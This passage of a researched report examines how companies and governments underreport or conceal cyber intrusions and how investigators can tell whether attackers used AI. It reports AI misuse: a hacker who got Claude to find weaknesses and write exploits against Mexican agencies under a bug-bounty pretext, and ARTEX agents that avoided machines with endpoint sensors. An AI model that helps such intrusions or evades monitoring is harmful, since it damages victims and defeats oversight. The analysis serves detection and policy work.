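Some of the gap comes from differences in what organizations report. The Dutch regulator said about 63 percent of its 2018 reports concerned personal data sent to the wrong recipient. If two thirds of the recent Dutch reports are of that kind, the remaining third still comes to about 62 per 100,000 people, more than fifteen times the Italian rate for breaches of all kinds. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland and deal mainly with the Irish regulator, which partly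 explains Ireland's position.

Habit probably explains much of the remaining difference between countries. The Netherlands introduced its own breach notification duty in January 2016, more than two years before the GDPR applied, which gave Dutch organizations time to learn what to report and their lawyers time to get used to advising them to report. The Dutch regulator received about 10,000 reports in 2017 and about 21,000 in 2018. In a country where few organizations report, a company that does stands out, which gives other companies a reason not to report.

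The differences imply that many organizations in the low-reporting countries are not complying. If Italian organizations had as many reportable breaches per head as Dutch ones and reported them as consistently, they would have sent in about 110,000 reports instead of 2,200. The true shortfall is probably smaller, because some Dutch organizations report minor mistakes that the law does not require them to. But the 110,000 estimate would have to be fifty times too high for Italian compliance to match the Dutch.

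The total for Europe has also grown. Mondaq reports 89,200 notifications in the GDPR's first twelve months. DLA Piper's January 2026 survey found an average of 443 a day over the previous year (about 160,000 in total), up 22 percent from the year before. The two sources do not cover exactly the same countries, so the comparison is rough.

Anyone tracking attacks can more safely compare each country with its own past than with its neighbours. Even that would become difficult if the EU adopts the Digital Omnibus proposal to require reports only of high-risk breaches, because the Dutch total could fall sharply even if attackers' behaviour stayed the same.

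### Studies of US state laws

American states adopted breach laws at different times, starting with California in 2003, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. The best-known study of this kind is *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), by Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti. They used consumers' identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, and accounted for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average.

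The study did not measure whether companies disclosed more breaches, and it could hardly have done so, because nobody had a list of the breaches that companies kept secret before the laws. The fall in identity theft is indirect evidence that the laws had some effect. People who received a notification letter may have frozen their credit, or companies may have protected data better to avoid sending letters, in which case a successful law could reduce the number of disclosures.

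The laws may also have increased the number of complaints, because someone who learns of a breach is more likely to check a bank statement, notice a fraud and complain. If so, identity theft actually fell by more than 6.1 percent.

A later study, Fabio Bisogni and Hadi Asghari's *More Than a Suspect* (2020), examined breaches and identity theft in the United States from 2005 to 2017 and found that the laws still slightly reduced identity theft. It also found that other people in the security field learn of more breaches when state attorneys general publish the notices they receive. This is one of the few findings directly about whether incidents come to light, and it concerns publication more than the duty to notify.

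*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, by Brad Greenwood and Paul Vaaler, found no consistent fall in the number or size of breaches after states passed their laws. This result is hard to interpret because a study of known breaches cannot show how many breaches a law prevented and how many it brought to light. If a law prevents 50 breaches and exposes 50 others that companies would have hidden, the number of known breaches stays the same.

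Some evidence suggests that notification laws can also make some managers more secretive. *The Unintended Cost of Data Breach Notification Laws* (Ivan Obaydin, Limin Xu and Ralf Zurbruegg, 2024) found that after states adopted these laws, the shares of affected companies became more prone to sudden crashes. The paper attributes this to managers holding back bad news until it came out all at once. Share prices are only indirect evidence of secrecy, since a breach can also cause a crash simply by being expensive.

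### Attacks that listed companies withheld

Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne came closer to measuring concealment in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (2018), which compared attacks that listed American companies disclosed with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. In the month an attack was discovered, the company's share price fell by about 3.6 percent if the company had withheld the attack and 0.7 percent if it had disclosed it. They concluded that managers tend to disclose milder attacks and withhold more severe ones.

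Amir, Levi and Livne then used these price falls to estimate when managers disclose an attack. A manager who thinks that investors suspect nothing has little reason to disclose. As suspicion grows, the share price already reflects some of the bad news, so the company gains less by staying silent. They estimated that managers disclose once investors think there is about a 40 percent chance that an attack has happened.

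The withheld attacks in the study are only those that someone eventually discovered. Outsiders are more likely to discover a large theft than a small one, so the attacks that stayed secret may be milder than the study suggests. Investors may also have punished the companies partly for hiding the attacks. Neither problem changes the finding that companies withheld some attacks that investors cared about a great deal.

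All of those attacks happened before the SEC's 2023 rule, when the commission had published guidance on cyberattacks but did not specifically require companies to file a notice about one. Most companies had to comply with the new rule from 18 December 2023. About a year later, the law firm Paul Hastings counted 75 incident filings from 48 companies and found that the number of disclosed incidents had risen by 60 percent since the rule took effect. Several thousand companies file reports with the SEC, so well under one in fifty had disclosed an incident. Part of the increase may reflect more attacks, since the count covers only disclosed incidents.

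The figures are also hard to use because companies can disclose an incident in two places. Item 1.05 of the form is for incidents a company has judged material, while Item 8.01 is for other events it chooses to announce. At first, many companies used Item 1.05 even when they had not decided whether an incident was material, or thought it was not. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC division responsible for company filings, asked them to report such cases under Item 8.01 so that investors would not mistake them for material ones. Most companies then did so. A count of Item 1.05 filings alone would therefore show a drop in the second half of 2024 caused by the change in filing practice rather than by fewer attacks or less willingness to disclose them.

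Most of the filings contain little information, and fewer than 10 percent of those Paul Hastings examined described the incident's material impact in any detail. The rule does not require a company to publish technical details that could hinder its response, and lawyers have good reason to keep the rest short.

An early filing can also be wrong about the attacker. In February 2024, UnitedHealth, one of the largest American companies, told investors that a suspected "nation-state associated" attacker had entered the systems of its payments subsidiary, Change Healthcare. About a week later, the company confirmed that the attacker was a criminal ransomware group, ALPHV. Because first filings can contain such errors, it would be unwise to rely on them to establish whether an AI model took part.

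In May 2025 the American Bankers Association and four other financial trade groups petitioned the SEC to repeal the rule, Item 1.05. They argued that it makes companies announce attacks before they have dealt with them, and that it interferes with confidential reporting to other agencies. Repeal would remove a small public source of data, and reports to CISA under CIRCIA would not replace it because they would normally stay confidential.

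### Whether the reports mention AI

None of these studies measured how often reports mention that the attacker used AI. The Swiss NCSC came closest on 24 November 2026, when its *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* announced the first reports of AI agents assisting attacks on Swiss organizations. The victims included critical infrastructure operators, and the attacks affected at least two sectors.

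By then the duty had been in force for almost twenty months, and the agency had received 422 compulsory reports by the end of June 2026. Perhaps attackers in Switzerland had only just begun to use agents. Some of the earlier reports may also have described attacks by agents that nobody had recognised, which is more plausible because Anthropic had disclosed the misuse of Claude Code a year before. The reports can show which explanation is right only if the victims looked for signs of AI and recorded what they found.

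In every case known to the agency, the attackers got into the victim's systems. AI agents surely fail sometimes, but the Swiss duty covers only attacks with serious effects, and an organization that blocks an attack has less reason to investigate how the attacker worked. Such data would therefore make agents look more successful than they are.

To find out whether a notification law brings more AI-assisted intrusions to light, researchers would need two things from before and after the law takes effect. They would need a record of intrusions that does not depend on victims' reports, such as the lists of victims that ransomware gangs post on their websites, so that they can check how many of those organizations reported. They would also need every report form to ask whether investigators looked for AI use, with separate answers for "found none" and "did not look". Without the "did not look"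 answer, a rise in reports that mention AI could just mean that more investigators had started looking for it.

CISA already takes voluntary incident reports, and compulsory reporting for critical infrastructure under CIRCIA cannot begin before 2027. If CISA adds a question about AI use to its voluntary form first and keeps the wording the same afterwards, the United States could compare reports of AI-assisted intrusions from before and after reporting became compulsory. Australia, Canada and Switzerland did not collect the data for such a comparison.

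## How companies and government agencies keep intrusions out of view

A company can often keep an intrusion quiet without lying about it. Between the first alert and a public notice, people decide how far to investigate, what to call the event, who may read the findings and whether it is serious enough to report, and any of these decisions can keep the intrusion out of the record. Nobody has identified any use of AI in most of the well-documented cases, but the same decisions would hide an AI-assisted intrusion. The well-documented cases all involve failed concealment, sometimes because investigators were already looking at the company for another reason, so the evidence leaves out companies that hid intrusions more skilfully.

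### Not finding out

Most notification laws apply only once an organization knows, or has good reason to believe, that something reportable has happened. If its staff delete malware from a server without checking what the attacker did there, they may never learn that personal data left the network. Staff can do this innocently, since wiping and rebuilding a machine is often the quickest way to get it working again.

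Between March and July 2024, KT, South Korea's largest telecom company, found malware on 43 of its servers. The malware included BPFDoor, a hidden program that lets an attacker return to a machine at will. According to Asia Business Daily's *KT Knew of 43 Malware-Infected Servers but Failed to Report*, KT dealt with the malware internally and did not tell the government, although some of the servers held names, phone numbers and email addresses. KT also did not analyse in detail whether personal data had leaked, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Korea’s Largest Telco KT Fined $38m After Femtocell Campaign*.

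The clean-up also misled the authorities a year later, when they inspected KT's servers after an attack on its rival SK Telecom that involved BPFDoor. They found no BPFDoor on KT's servers because KT had already deleted it. Money Today (2026) reports that logs from ten infected servers disappeared during the inspection in April 2025. When asked about the infected servers, KT told South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), that it had kept no data from them. According to Edaily, KT retracted this after the regulator's forensic work showed that someone had deleted the logs, and then handed over copies it had stored separately. The Investor quotes a PIPC official who saw signs of "an organized attempt to conceal the incident".

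KT also disposed of eight servers in three batches in August 2025, after a security publication warned that attackers might have entered its servers. It did not tell investigators about the backup logs until 18 September. 홍 (2026) reports in *KT 해킹 조사 방해 의혹…서버 고의 폐기 혐의 전직 간부 2명 송치* that police referred two former KT managers to prosecutors in December 2026. The police accuse them of denying the intrusion after a warning and of deliberately destroying servers so that nobody could recover the logs.

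Government investigators eventually counted 94 infected servers and 103 types of malware, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't urges KT to waive contract termination fees over hacking incident* (2025). The first infection occurred in April 2022, and KT had deleted data from 41 servers. The PIPC could not determine whether the attackers had taken more than it already knew about, because the network logs no longer existed.

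LG U+, a smaller rival, reformatted or discarded servers after a separate intrusion. PIPC (2026) announced that it was referring LG U+ to investigators for tampering with evidence and had fined KT 53.979 billion won (about $38 million) for violating the privacy law. Two of South Korea's three mobile network operators have now been accused of destroying evidence.

A destroyed log is worse than a late report for anyone trying to establish whether an attacker used AI. A late report can still be complete, but investigators cannot recover an attacker's commands from a server that the company has scrapped and never backed up.

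South Korea has since given companies less reason to avoid investigating. An amendment to its privacy law, passed in February 2026, requires a company to notify people when there is a "possibility" of a breach, even if it has not confirmed one, according to *Cybersecurity 2026* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2026). This should bring in more reports, including some about intrusions in which the attacker took nothing. It will do less to expose a company that deletes the malware and tells nobody about it.

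### Calling the intrusion something else, and paying for silence

In October 2016, hackers got into Uber's private account on GitHub, a platform where programmers store code. The code contained keys to Uber's data store at Amazon, and the hackers used them to copy records that included the names and licence numbers of about 600,000 drivers. They also took the personal details of 57 million customers, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*.

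Uber had a bug bounty programme, which paid outside researchers for finding and reporting flaws. Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, and a group of staff tracked the hackers down and pressed them to sign a non-disclosure agreement that described the hack as "research" under this programme. If everyone had accepted that description, Uber would have had no intrusion to report. Uber paid the hackers $100,000, and they agreed to delete the data.

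*USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), the appeal court's ruling in Sullivan's criminal case, describes how he hid facts about the breach from regulators and from senior colleagues at Uber. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating a very similar breach at Uber from 2014, and Sullivan had testified to it about the company's encryption. He then approved new statements telling the FTC that Uber's private data at Amazon was encrypted, although the hackers had just copied unencrypted private data from there. He did not tell Uber's general counsel about the payment or the agreement. When Dara Khosrowshahi took over as chief executive in 2017, Sullivan falsely told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi found out, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach more than a year after it had happened.

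A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, the crime of concealing a felony, and a judge gave him three years' probation. On appeal, he argued that the agreement had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. The court rejected this argument. The US Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal in its *Order List* (2026) for 29 June.

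The conviction may frighten other security chiefs less than expected. The obstruction charge was possible only because the FTC was investigating Uber at the time, and most companies are not under investigation when attackers break in. The breach might also have stayed secret if Uber had kept the chief executive who knew about the agreement.

Ransomware victims pay for silence more routinely. Many gangs copy an organization's data before locking it and threaten to publish it, so a victim that pays is partly buying a promise to delete the copies and keep its name off the gang's website. That promise is unreliable. When British police and their partners took over the LockBit gang's systems in 2024, they found data belonging to victims who had paid. Paying can still keep the attack quiet, because a victim that pays early may never be named on the website.

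### Putting lawyers in charge of the investigation

A company that expects lawsuits after a breach usually calls a law firm early, and the law firm hires the forensic investigators. US law generally protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients, and documents they prepare because they expect litigation. This material is called privileged, and plaintiffs normally cannot demand to see it. If the investigators work for the lawyers, their findings may be privileged too.

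Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods write in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* that this promise of confidentiality is the main reason lawyers now dominate the response to breaches. But the promise is uncertain. The factors they say matter in court include whether outside lawyers hired and supervised the security firm, who paid it, whom else it worked with and what its reports contain.

In 2019 a hacker copied data on about 100 million Americans from Capital One, a US bank. The bank's lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate, and the bank tried to withhold Mandiant's report from customers who were suing it. But Mandiant already had a contract with the bank for much the same work, and the bank had shared the report with about fifty employees, four regulators and its accountant. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to the customers.

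Rulings like this are one reason lawyers discourage investigators from writing down their conclusions. If investigators brief only the lawyers, and only by phone, the company's engineers may not learn exactly how the attacker got in.

Legal privilege does not excuse a company from a duty to report, because it protects communications, not the underlying facts. But since none of the main reporting laws requires companies to disclose what tools the attacker used, any evidence of AI would probably stay in the privileged part of the findings.

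### Not telling the board

Cybersecurity leaders sometimes don't tell the executives and board members who could disclose an intrusion. VikingCloud, a security company, surveyed 200 cybersecurity leaders in the United States, Britain and Ireland. Cybersecurity Dive reported that 48 percent had not told their executive leadership or board about a "material" incident in the past year. The leading reasons were fear of financial or reputational harm if the incident became public or had regulatory consequences (44 percent) and fear that leadership would punish people (40 percent).

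The survey counts people who withheld at least one incident, so its result does not mean that companies hide half of their breaches. Suppose 100 security leaders each dealt with ten serious incidents in a year, and 48 of them kept one from the board. The survey result would be 48 percent, but the leaders would have withheld only 4.8 percent of the incidents.

The figure has other problems. Scott Kimpel, a lawyer at Hunton Andrews Kurth, pointed out that the research does not define "material cybersecurity incident", and that many companies' plans require staff to tell the board only in very limited circumstances. VikingCloud did not ask whether the companies were publicly traded, so it is unclear how many of the incidents fell under the SEC's disclosure rule. The respondents came from healthcare, retail, hospitality, food service and travel. Of these respondents, 43 percent held top executive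 posts, so it is not obvious whom besides the board they were supposed to inform.

Another security company, Bitdefender, asked more directly about pressure to keep quiet. In its 2023 survey of more than 400 IT and security professionals, 42 percent said that someone had told them to keep a breach confidential when they knew it should be reported, and 30 percent said they had kept one confidential. In its 2025 survey of 1,200 professionals, 58 percent said that someone had told them to keep a breach confidential when they believed it needed to be disclosed.

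The apparent steep rise may partly reflect a change in the countries surveyed. The later survey added Singapore, where about three quarters of respondents reported such pressure, and dropped Spain. In the United States, which was in both surveys, the share rose only from 71 to about 74 percent.

The OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks and Data Breaches Highlight Security Gaps*, a machine-written summary of Bitdefender's 2026 survey, mentions underreporting and states that 59.2 percent of respondents had experienced AI-driven social engineering (attempts to trick people into giving an attacker access) in the previous twelve months. Many of those attempts presumably failed, so they were near misses. Even so, the survey contrasts sharply with official reports, since the Swiss agency announced its first reports of attacks assisted by AI agents only in November 2026. Security staff are apparently willing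 to say in a survey that attackers used AI, though it is unclear how they knew.

Both companies sell security services or products, and frightening results help sell them. Their surveys are still decent evidence that the practice is common, because many security staff admit to it or complain of it and have little to gain by inventing it. The surveys do not show what share of intrusions go unreported, because respondents did not count their incidents. They also do not show how often anyone broke the law, since a company may not have to report a breach that someone wants kept confidential.

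### Immaterial, hypothetical or "limited"

If executives do hear of an intrusion, they may decide that it is not material, a judgment for which there is no fixed threshold. A theft of source code might cost a company nothing, or it might help an attacker break into its customers' systems a year later. A listed company that judges the theft immaterial normally does not have to file anything or explain its reasoning, so a wrong judgment usually leaves no public trace. Amir and colleagues found that managers tend to withhold the more severe attacks, so some of these judgments are probably wrong.

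The SEC got an unusual look at how companies handle such decisions when it investigated firms that the SolarWinds attack might have affected. In October 2024 four technology companies agreed to pay penalties over what they had told investors. The table summarises the SEC's findings, as reproduced in *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* (Dissent, 2024).

| Company | What it told investors | What it knew | Penalty |
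|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Described the risk of cyberattacks as hypothetical | It had suffered two intrusions in which attackers took gigabytes of data | $4 million |
| Avaya | The attacker had accessed a "limited number" of its email messages | The attacker had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage | $1 million |
| Check Point | Described intrusions and their risks in generic terms | Attackers had entered its systems | $995,000 |
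| Mimecast | Disclosed the attack without saying what kind of code the attacker took or how many encrypted credentials the attacker accessed | Those details | $990,000 |

The companies neither admitted nor denied the findings. Avaya's statement could have been accurate about the emails and still misled investors, because it left out the files. The SEC also charged Unisys over its disclosure controls, the procedures for getting such facts to the people who write the filings. The failure to tell the board and the misleading filing can therefore be parts of the same problem.

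Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. They thought that the missing details were immaterial and that the commission was second-guessing the companies. The regulators could not agree on what was material even years later, after an investigation, so a company can usually find a respectable argument for staying silent in the first week.

The SEC has since become less aggressive. It had also sued SolarWinds itself and the company's security chief, Timothy Brown, but dropped the case in November 2025. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) calls the decision an exercise of its discretion.

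KT's July 2025 statement to its customers may also have been narrowly true. The company told them, in effect, that BPFDoor had not turned up on its servers. KT had found BPFDoor there the year before, but a new search might have found nothing if it had deleted every copy. In October 2026 a member of parliament raised this with the chair of the country's media and communications regulator. The chair replied that it could amount to giving customers a false explanation, and that the law would allow a ban on signing up new customers, according to 안 and 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] KT 해킹 숨기고 '안전 홍보' 의혹⋯김종철 "신규 가입 제한도 검토*.

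A simpler method is to report an intrusion late. Police told KT on 1 September 2025 that thieves were charging small purchases to its customers' phones. KT blocked the abnormal traffic but did not report an intrusion until 8 September, after it had identified the illegal base station the thieves were using. Investigators said KT could be fined up to 30 million won (about $21,000) for this delay, the same maximum as for never reporting the malware.

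A company can also report one part of an incident and leave out another. PIPC found that GS Retail, a South Korean retailer, reported a data breach but failed to report within 72 hours a further leak that affected 1,599 people. Such an omission is hard to spot from outside because the records already show that the company reported.

### Comparing reports with attackers' own records

The FBI entered the systems of the Hive ransomware gang in July 2022 and spent about six months there, quietly giving victims the keys to unlock their files. This access also let it compare the gang's records with the reports victims had made. When the operation became public in January 2023, FBI Director Christopher Wray said that only about 20 percent of Hive's victims had reported to law enforcement.

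This may be the best single figure on how often victims stay silent, because it doesn't rely on survey answers or a gang's public boasts. But it covers only one gang, with victims in more than 80 countries. It also counts only reports to law enforcement, so some of the other 80 percent may have told a regulator or their customers.

A newer count supports the same conclusion but should be read with more caution. BlackFog, which sells software to prevent data theft, counted 264 publicly disclosed ransomware attacks and 2,160 undisclosed ones in the first quarter of 2026. By this count, victims had disclosed about 11 percent of attacks. BlackFog finds undisclosed attacks largely through the websites where gangs name their victims.

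Gangs sometimes name organizations they never broke into, but even if a fifth of the 2,160 undisclosed attacks never happened, the disclosed share would rise only to 13 percent. Delay could matter much more, because many organizations take months to finish investigating and send out letters. If a third of the undisclosed victims eventually went public, the share would reach 41 percent. But gangs may never name the victims who pay quickly, so the true number of undisclosed attacks could be higher than 2,160.

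An organization whose attack BlackFog lists as undisclosed may still have filed a confidential report with a regulator within hours. Neither BlackFog's 11 percent nor the FBI's 20 percent is therefore an estimate of how many victims break notification laws.

Both figures also concern ransomware, whose victims have more reason than most to ask for help. Organizations are unlikely to report a larger share of intrusions in which a spy quietly copies documents, and no gang will post those victims' names online.

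### Government agencies

Government agencies can hide intrusions in most of the ways companies do, and they can also classify the facts or ask a court to ban publication. They have no share price to protect, but an intrusion can expose informants, embarrass a minister or upset an ally.

Britain's Ministry of Defence kept a data leak secret for almost two years with the help of a court order. The leak was a mistake rather than an intrusion. In February 2022 someone working for the ministry emailed the wrong people a spreadsheet with details of almost 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. Many of them had worked with British forces and feared the Taliban. The ministry learned of the leak in August 2023, when some of the data appeared on Facebook. In September the High Court granted a superinjunction, which banned people from revealing the leak or the existence of the order.

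The ban lasted until July 2025. In the meantime, the government secretly set up a scheme to bring people on the list to Britain. The ministry told the data protection regulator about the leak in confidence in 2023, so an official count of reports could have included it while newspapers were barred from mentioning it.

The government argued for secrecy on the serious ground that the Taliban might kill people if they learned of the list and got hold of it. In May 2024 a High Court judge, Martin Chamberlain, decided to lift the order, but the Court of Appeal kept it in force. A 2025 review for the government concluded that being on the list was unlikely, on its own, to make someone a target. It added that the secret measures might have made the list seem more valuable to the Taliban.

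Some Mexican government agencies denied that a hacker using AI had broken into their systems. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the hacker had used Anthropic's Claude to attack Mexican government bodies, starting in December 2025, and had stolen about 150 gigabytes of data. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, had found the hacker's conversations with Claude. The hacker had asked it to look for weaknesses and write programs to exploit them, and had presented the work as part of a bug bounty, the label Uber also used to hide its breach.

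Gambit's list of victims included the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, several state governments and a water utility. The electoral institute said it had not identified any breach or unauthorised access in recent months. The state of Jalisco denied a breach and said only federal networks had been affected. Other bodies on the list did not comment. Bloomberg's report included no forensic evidence for either denial.

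Anthropic said it had investigated Gambit's findings, stopped the activity and banned the accounts. The conversations and Anthropic's response make it very likely that someone used Claude to attack Mexican government systems. They are weaker evidence about which agencies lost data, and how much. For instance, Gambit's figure of 195 million taxpayer records is well above Mexico's population of about 130 million, so the data must include companies, duplicates or dead people. An outside investigator would need the agencies' own logs, or stolen files to compare with the agencies' records, to settle what the attacker took.

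The two denials also differ. The electoral institute's statement would be accurate even if an attacker had got in unnoticed. Jalisco's statement is stronger about its own systems, but it also implies that attackers did get into federal ones. Someone counting AI-assisted intrusions could reasonably record the case as one campaign with an unknown number of victims.

### When silence or a denial is justified

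An organization that says little in the first days may not know much. In the KT case, investigators raised their count of infected servers from 43 in their interim findings to 94 in their final ones, less than two months later. The first number came from KT, which had reasons to keep it low, but an honest company can also undercount when it has checked only some of its machines. If it later doubles the number it announced, customers may suspect a cover-up.

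Publicity can also help the attacker. An intruder who learns that the victim has noticed may delete evidence or hurry to copy more data before losing access. If the intruder used a software flaw that has no fix yet, a detailed announcement helps other criminals find it. The SEC's rule therefore allows a company to delay its filing if the US attorney general finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. In April 2024, the telecom company AT&T discovered the theft of call records covering nearly all its mobile customers. It waited until July to disclose the theft because the Justice Department had twice approved a delay, which would have looked like concealment to outsiders.

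Sometimes people suspect an attack when there was none. Over one week in November 2026, technology failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the US aviation regulator grounded flights nationwide. Many people wondered whether attackers were using AI. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack. The director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on work to patch security flaws.

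A denial of this kind deserves more trust when the organization names another cause that someone can check. For example, an auditor could compare the time of the NSA's outage with its patching records, though the public is unlikely to see either. The Mexican electoral institute said only that it had found nothing, and outsiders can learn very little from that without knowing how hard it looked.

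## Can the victim tell that AI was used?

An organization may be unable to tell whether an attacker used an AI model, even after a thorough search of its systems, because it cannot see the attacker's prompts. Victims sometimes find good clues, but proof usually comes from the attacker's own machines, as it did after a hacker stole data from South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026.

### What an intrusion leaves behind

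Suppose an intruder finds a flaw in a bank's website, steals an employee's password from the database behind it, logs in to another machine and copies customer files. The web server records each request, its time and the internet address it came from. The login system records the account and whether the password was right. If the bank has installed an endpoint sensor (security software that monitors a single machine), it records which programs ran and the text of each command. A firewall may record how much data left the network.

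None of these records shows who or what composed a command. A command that lists the administrators of a Windows network is the same string of characters whether a person typed it, a person pasted it from a chatbot, or an AI agent issued it. The internet address the command came from doesn't help much either, because attackers usually route their traffic through rented or hijacked computers.

ARTEX, the open-source attack tool that Censys looked for in its scans, is a good example. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a developer using the name Autumn-27 released it in July 2026. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and a team of AI agents turns it into commands and runs them. ARTEX has no model of its own and sends its prompts to an outside one, most often a cheap DeepSeek model. The developer said the tool was for authorised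 security testing and withdrew it on 8 October, but copies still circulate.

The FBI sorted ARTEX attacks into the categories of MITRE ATT&CK, the public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The FBI's list includes SQL injection (entering database commands into a web form), stolen passwords, and web shells, which are small programs for controlling a web server remotely. Human attackers used all of these long before they had AI models to help. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used the tool, including Salt Typhoon, which the US government ties to China, and says they used it to speed up their existing work. A victim might therefore see a known group using familiar techniques more quickly than before.

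Lighter help from AI leaves even less evidence. *Codex Red*, by Huntress, a security firm that monitors its customers' computers, says attackers have come to rely on AI to draft scripts and assemble commands. If a person then runs the commands by hand, their timing won't show that AI was used.

The victim may also lack the records that would best show whether AI was used. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) summarises a CrowdStrike report on a China-linked group that used ARTEX against more than 200 organizations in 11 days. The agents deliberately avoided machines with endpoint sensors, which record commands. This leaves the victim without much of the evidence that might distinguish an agent from a person.

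### Signs that can point to AI

| Sign | Where investigators find it | What else could explain it | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many commands in a short time | Victim's logs | Ordinary scripts and scanners | Weak alone, better if the attacker also corrects errors within seconds |
| Leftover strings from a known AI tool | Victim's logs and files | Someone copied or planted them | Strong, until attackers remove them |
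| Code in a model's style | Scripts and malware | A tidy programmer, or borrowed code | Weak |
| Malware that contacts a model | The malware itself, network logs | A researcher's prototype | Strong |
| Prompt logs | Attacker's machines | Work unrelated to this intrusion | Very strong if targets and times match |

Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* describes intrusions with more than 270 commands in an hour, or about one every 13 seconds. A person could keep up that pace for a while but would have little time to read the results. An ordinary script could issue all 270 in a few seconds. Speed is therefore evidence of automation but not specifically of AI, because attackers automated their work long before they had AI.

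The response to a failed command is more revealing. A simple script stops or carries on regardless, and a person may need a few minutes to work out what went wrong. An agent can read the error message and send a corrected command within seconds, and can do this repeatedly. To see this pattern, investigators need accurate timestamps and preferably the output of each command, which many sensors do not save.

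Even a fairly good sign can mislead when agents are rare. In an invented example, agents carry out 10 of every 100 intrusions, and this fast, adaptive pattern appears in 8 of them. It also seems to appear in 9 of the other 90, because some human attackers have excellent scripts. Investigators who rely on the pattern will blame agents for 17 intrusions and be right about 8. If agents carried out 50 of the 100 and the pattern appeared at the same rates, investigators would blame agents for 45 and be right about 40. Investigators therefore need some idea of how common agents are before they can interpret a clue, but they are supposed to get that idea from the clues.

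Strings left by a particular tool are less ambiguous. In ARTEX intrusions, Huntress found "zz" strings and leaked "intent IDs". The IDs are presumably labels the tool uses to track its tasks, and a person would have no reason to type them. But anyone can edit an open-source tool, so attackers may soon remove these strings. The strings also show only that the attacker used the tool, not how much a person directed it.

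An attack on customers of ConnectWise, which makes software for companies that run other firms' computers, shows the limits of victims' data as evidence of AI use. The attacker gained access to more than 2,250 customer accounts, according to the FBI, which lists the attack as an ARTEX case. Microsoft concluded that an AI agent had driven the attack. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* reports that Huntress' own data were consistent with that conclusion and describes scripted tools steered by an operator. But one would also expect to see scripted tools and a human operator in an attack without AI, so a company that had not heard Microsoft's conclusion might well have recorded the attack as one carried out without AI.

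HP based its conclusion about the heavily commented French scripts it found in 2024 on their code style. Style is a weaker clue now because so many programmers use AI, including those whose code attackers borrow. An attacker can also tell the model to leave out the comments. At best, style shows that a model wrote some of the code at some point, not that it helped run the attack.

Malware that contacts a model is much better evidence. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described LameHug, a program that sent written instructions to a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba and ran the commands it got back. Analysts could read the instructions in the malware. A victim could also look in its network logs for connections to the service hosting the model, although a company whose staff use that service would see many legitimate ones.

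Analysts can still miscount such malware. In August 2025 the security firm ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, ransomware that used a model to write its scripts. Researchers at New York University then said it was their own prototype. ESET was right that the program used AI, but nobody had used it in an attack.

### Prompt logs

Programs such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex save a log of the user's prompts on the machine where they run. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, has collected many such logs from people using AI for malicious work. These logs often include plain statements of the user's aim, which no victim's logs can contain.

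A log of this kind proves that someone used AI, but not necessarily that an intrusion followed. In one case Talos studied, the logs showed a model drafting messages for a mass email campaign but did not confirm that anyone had sent them. In another, Talos recovered no conversation, but it had the operator's written instructions to the AI, a list of 121 kinds of command the AI could run without asking, the attack tools and some of their output. The instructions are still strong evidence of AI use, because an operator would have little reason to write them for an assistant they did not use.

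Trent reports that in one intrusion, ARTEX's agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens (short pieces of text) for planning alone. None of that text would appear on the victim's machines. Investigators mostly get the attacker's copy when the attacker is careless, so the cases where they can prove AI was used will overrepresent careless attackers.

### The attacks on South Korean banks

Shinhan Bank, one of South Korea's largest, told the Financial Supervisory Service on the afternoon of 30 September 2026 that some loan customers' data had leaked (NewsTomato, *신한은행, 주민번호 등 고객정보 유출…금감원 현장조사*, 2026). The regulator sent inspectors that afternoon (임, *신한은행 대출 모집 정보 유출…금감원, 긴급 현장점검*, 2026). Yegaram Savings Bank discovered an intrusion on 30 September. It published a notice on 2 October and reportedly told the authorities at once (NewsTomato, *예가람저축은행, 해킹으로 4만건 개인정보 유출*, 2026).

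The first two victims noticed the intrusions themselves and came forward quickly, though it is unclear which noticed first. The table adds the other early cases, with details from *해킹 공격에 줄줄이 뚫려⋯최대 4만여명 개인정보 유출* (이, 2026) and *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (Park, 2026).

| Firm | Timing | Way in | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shinhan Bank | Told the regulator on 30 September; public on 1 October | Lookup service for loan brokers | About 25,000 |
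| Yegaram Savings Bank | Found on 30 September, reportedly told the authorities at once; public on 2 October | Server with customer data | About 40,000 |
| KB Kookmin Bank | Public by 2 October | Employees' mobile work system | 119 |
| Hana Bank | Public by 2 October | Sales support system | 89 |
| BNK Busan Bank | Public by 2 October | Employees' mobile sales system | 11 contract developers |
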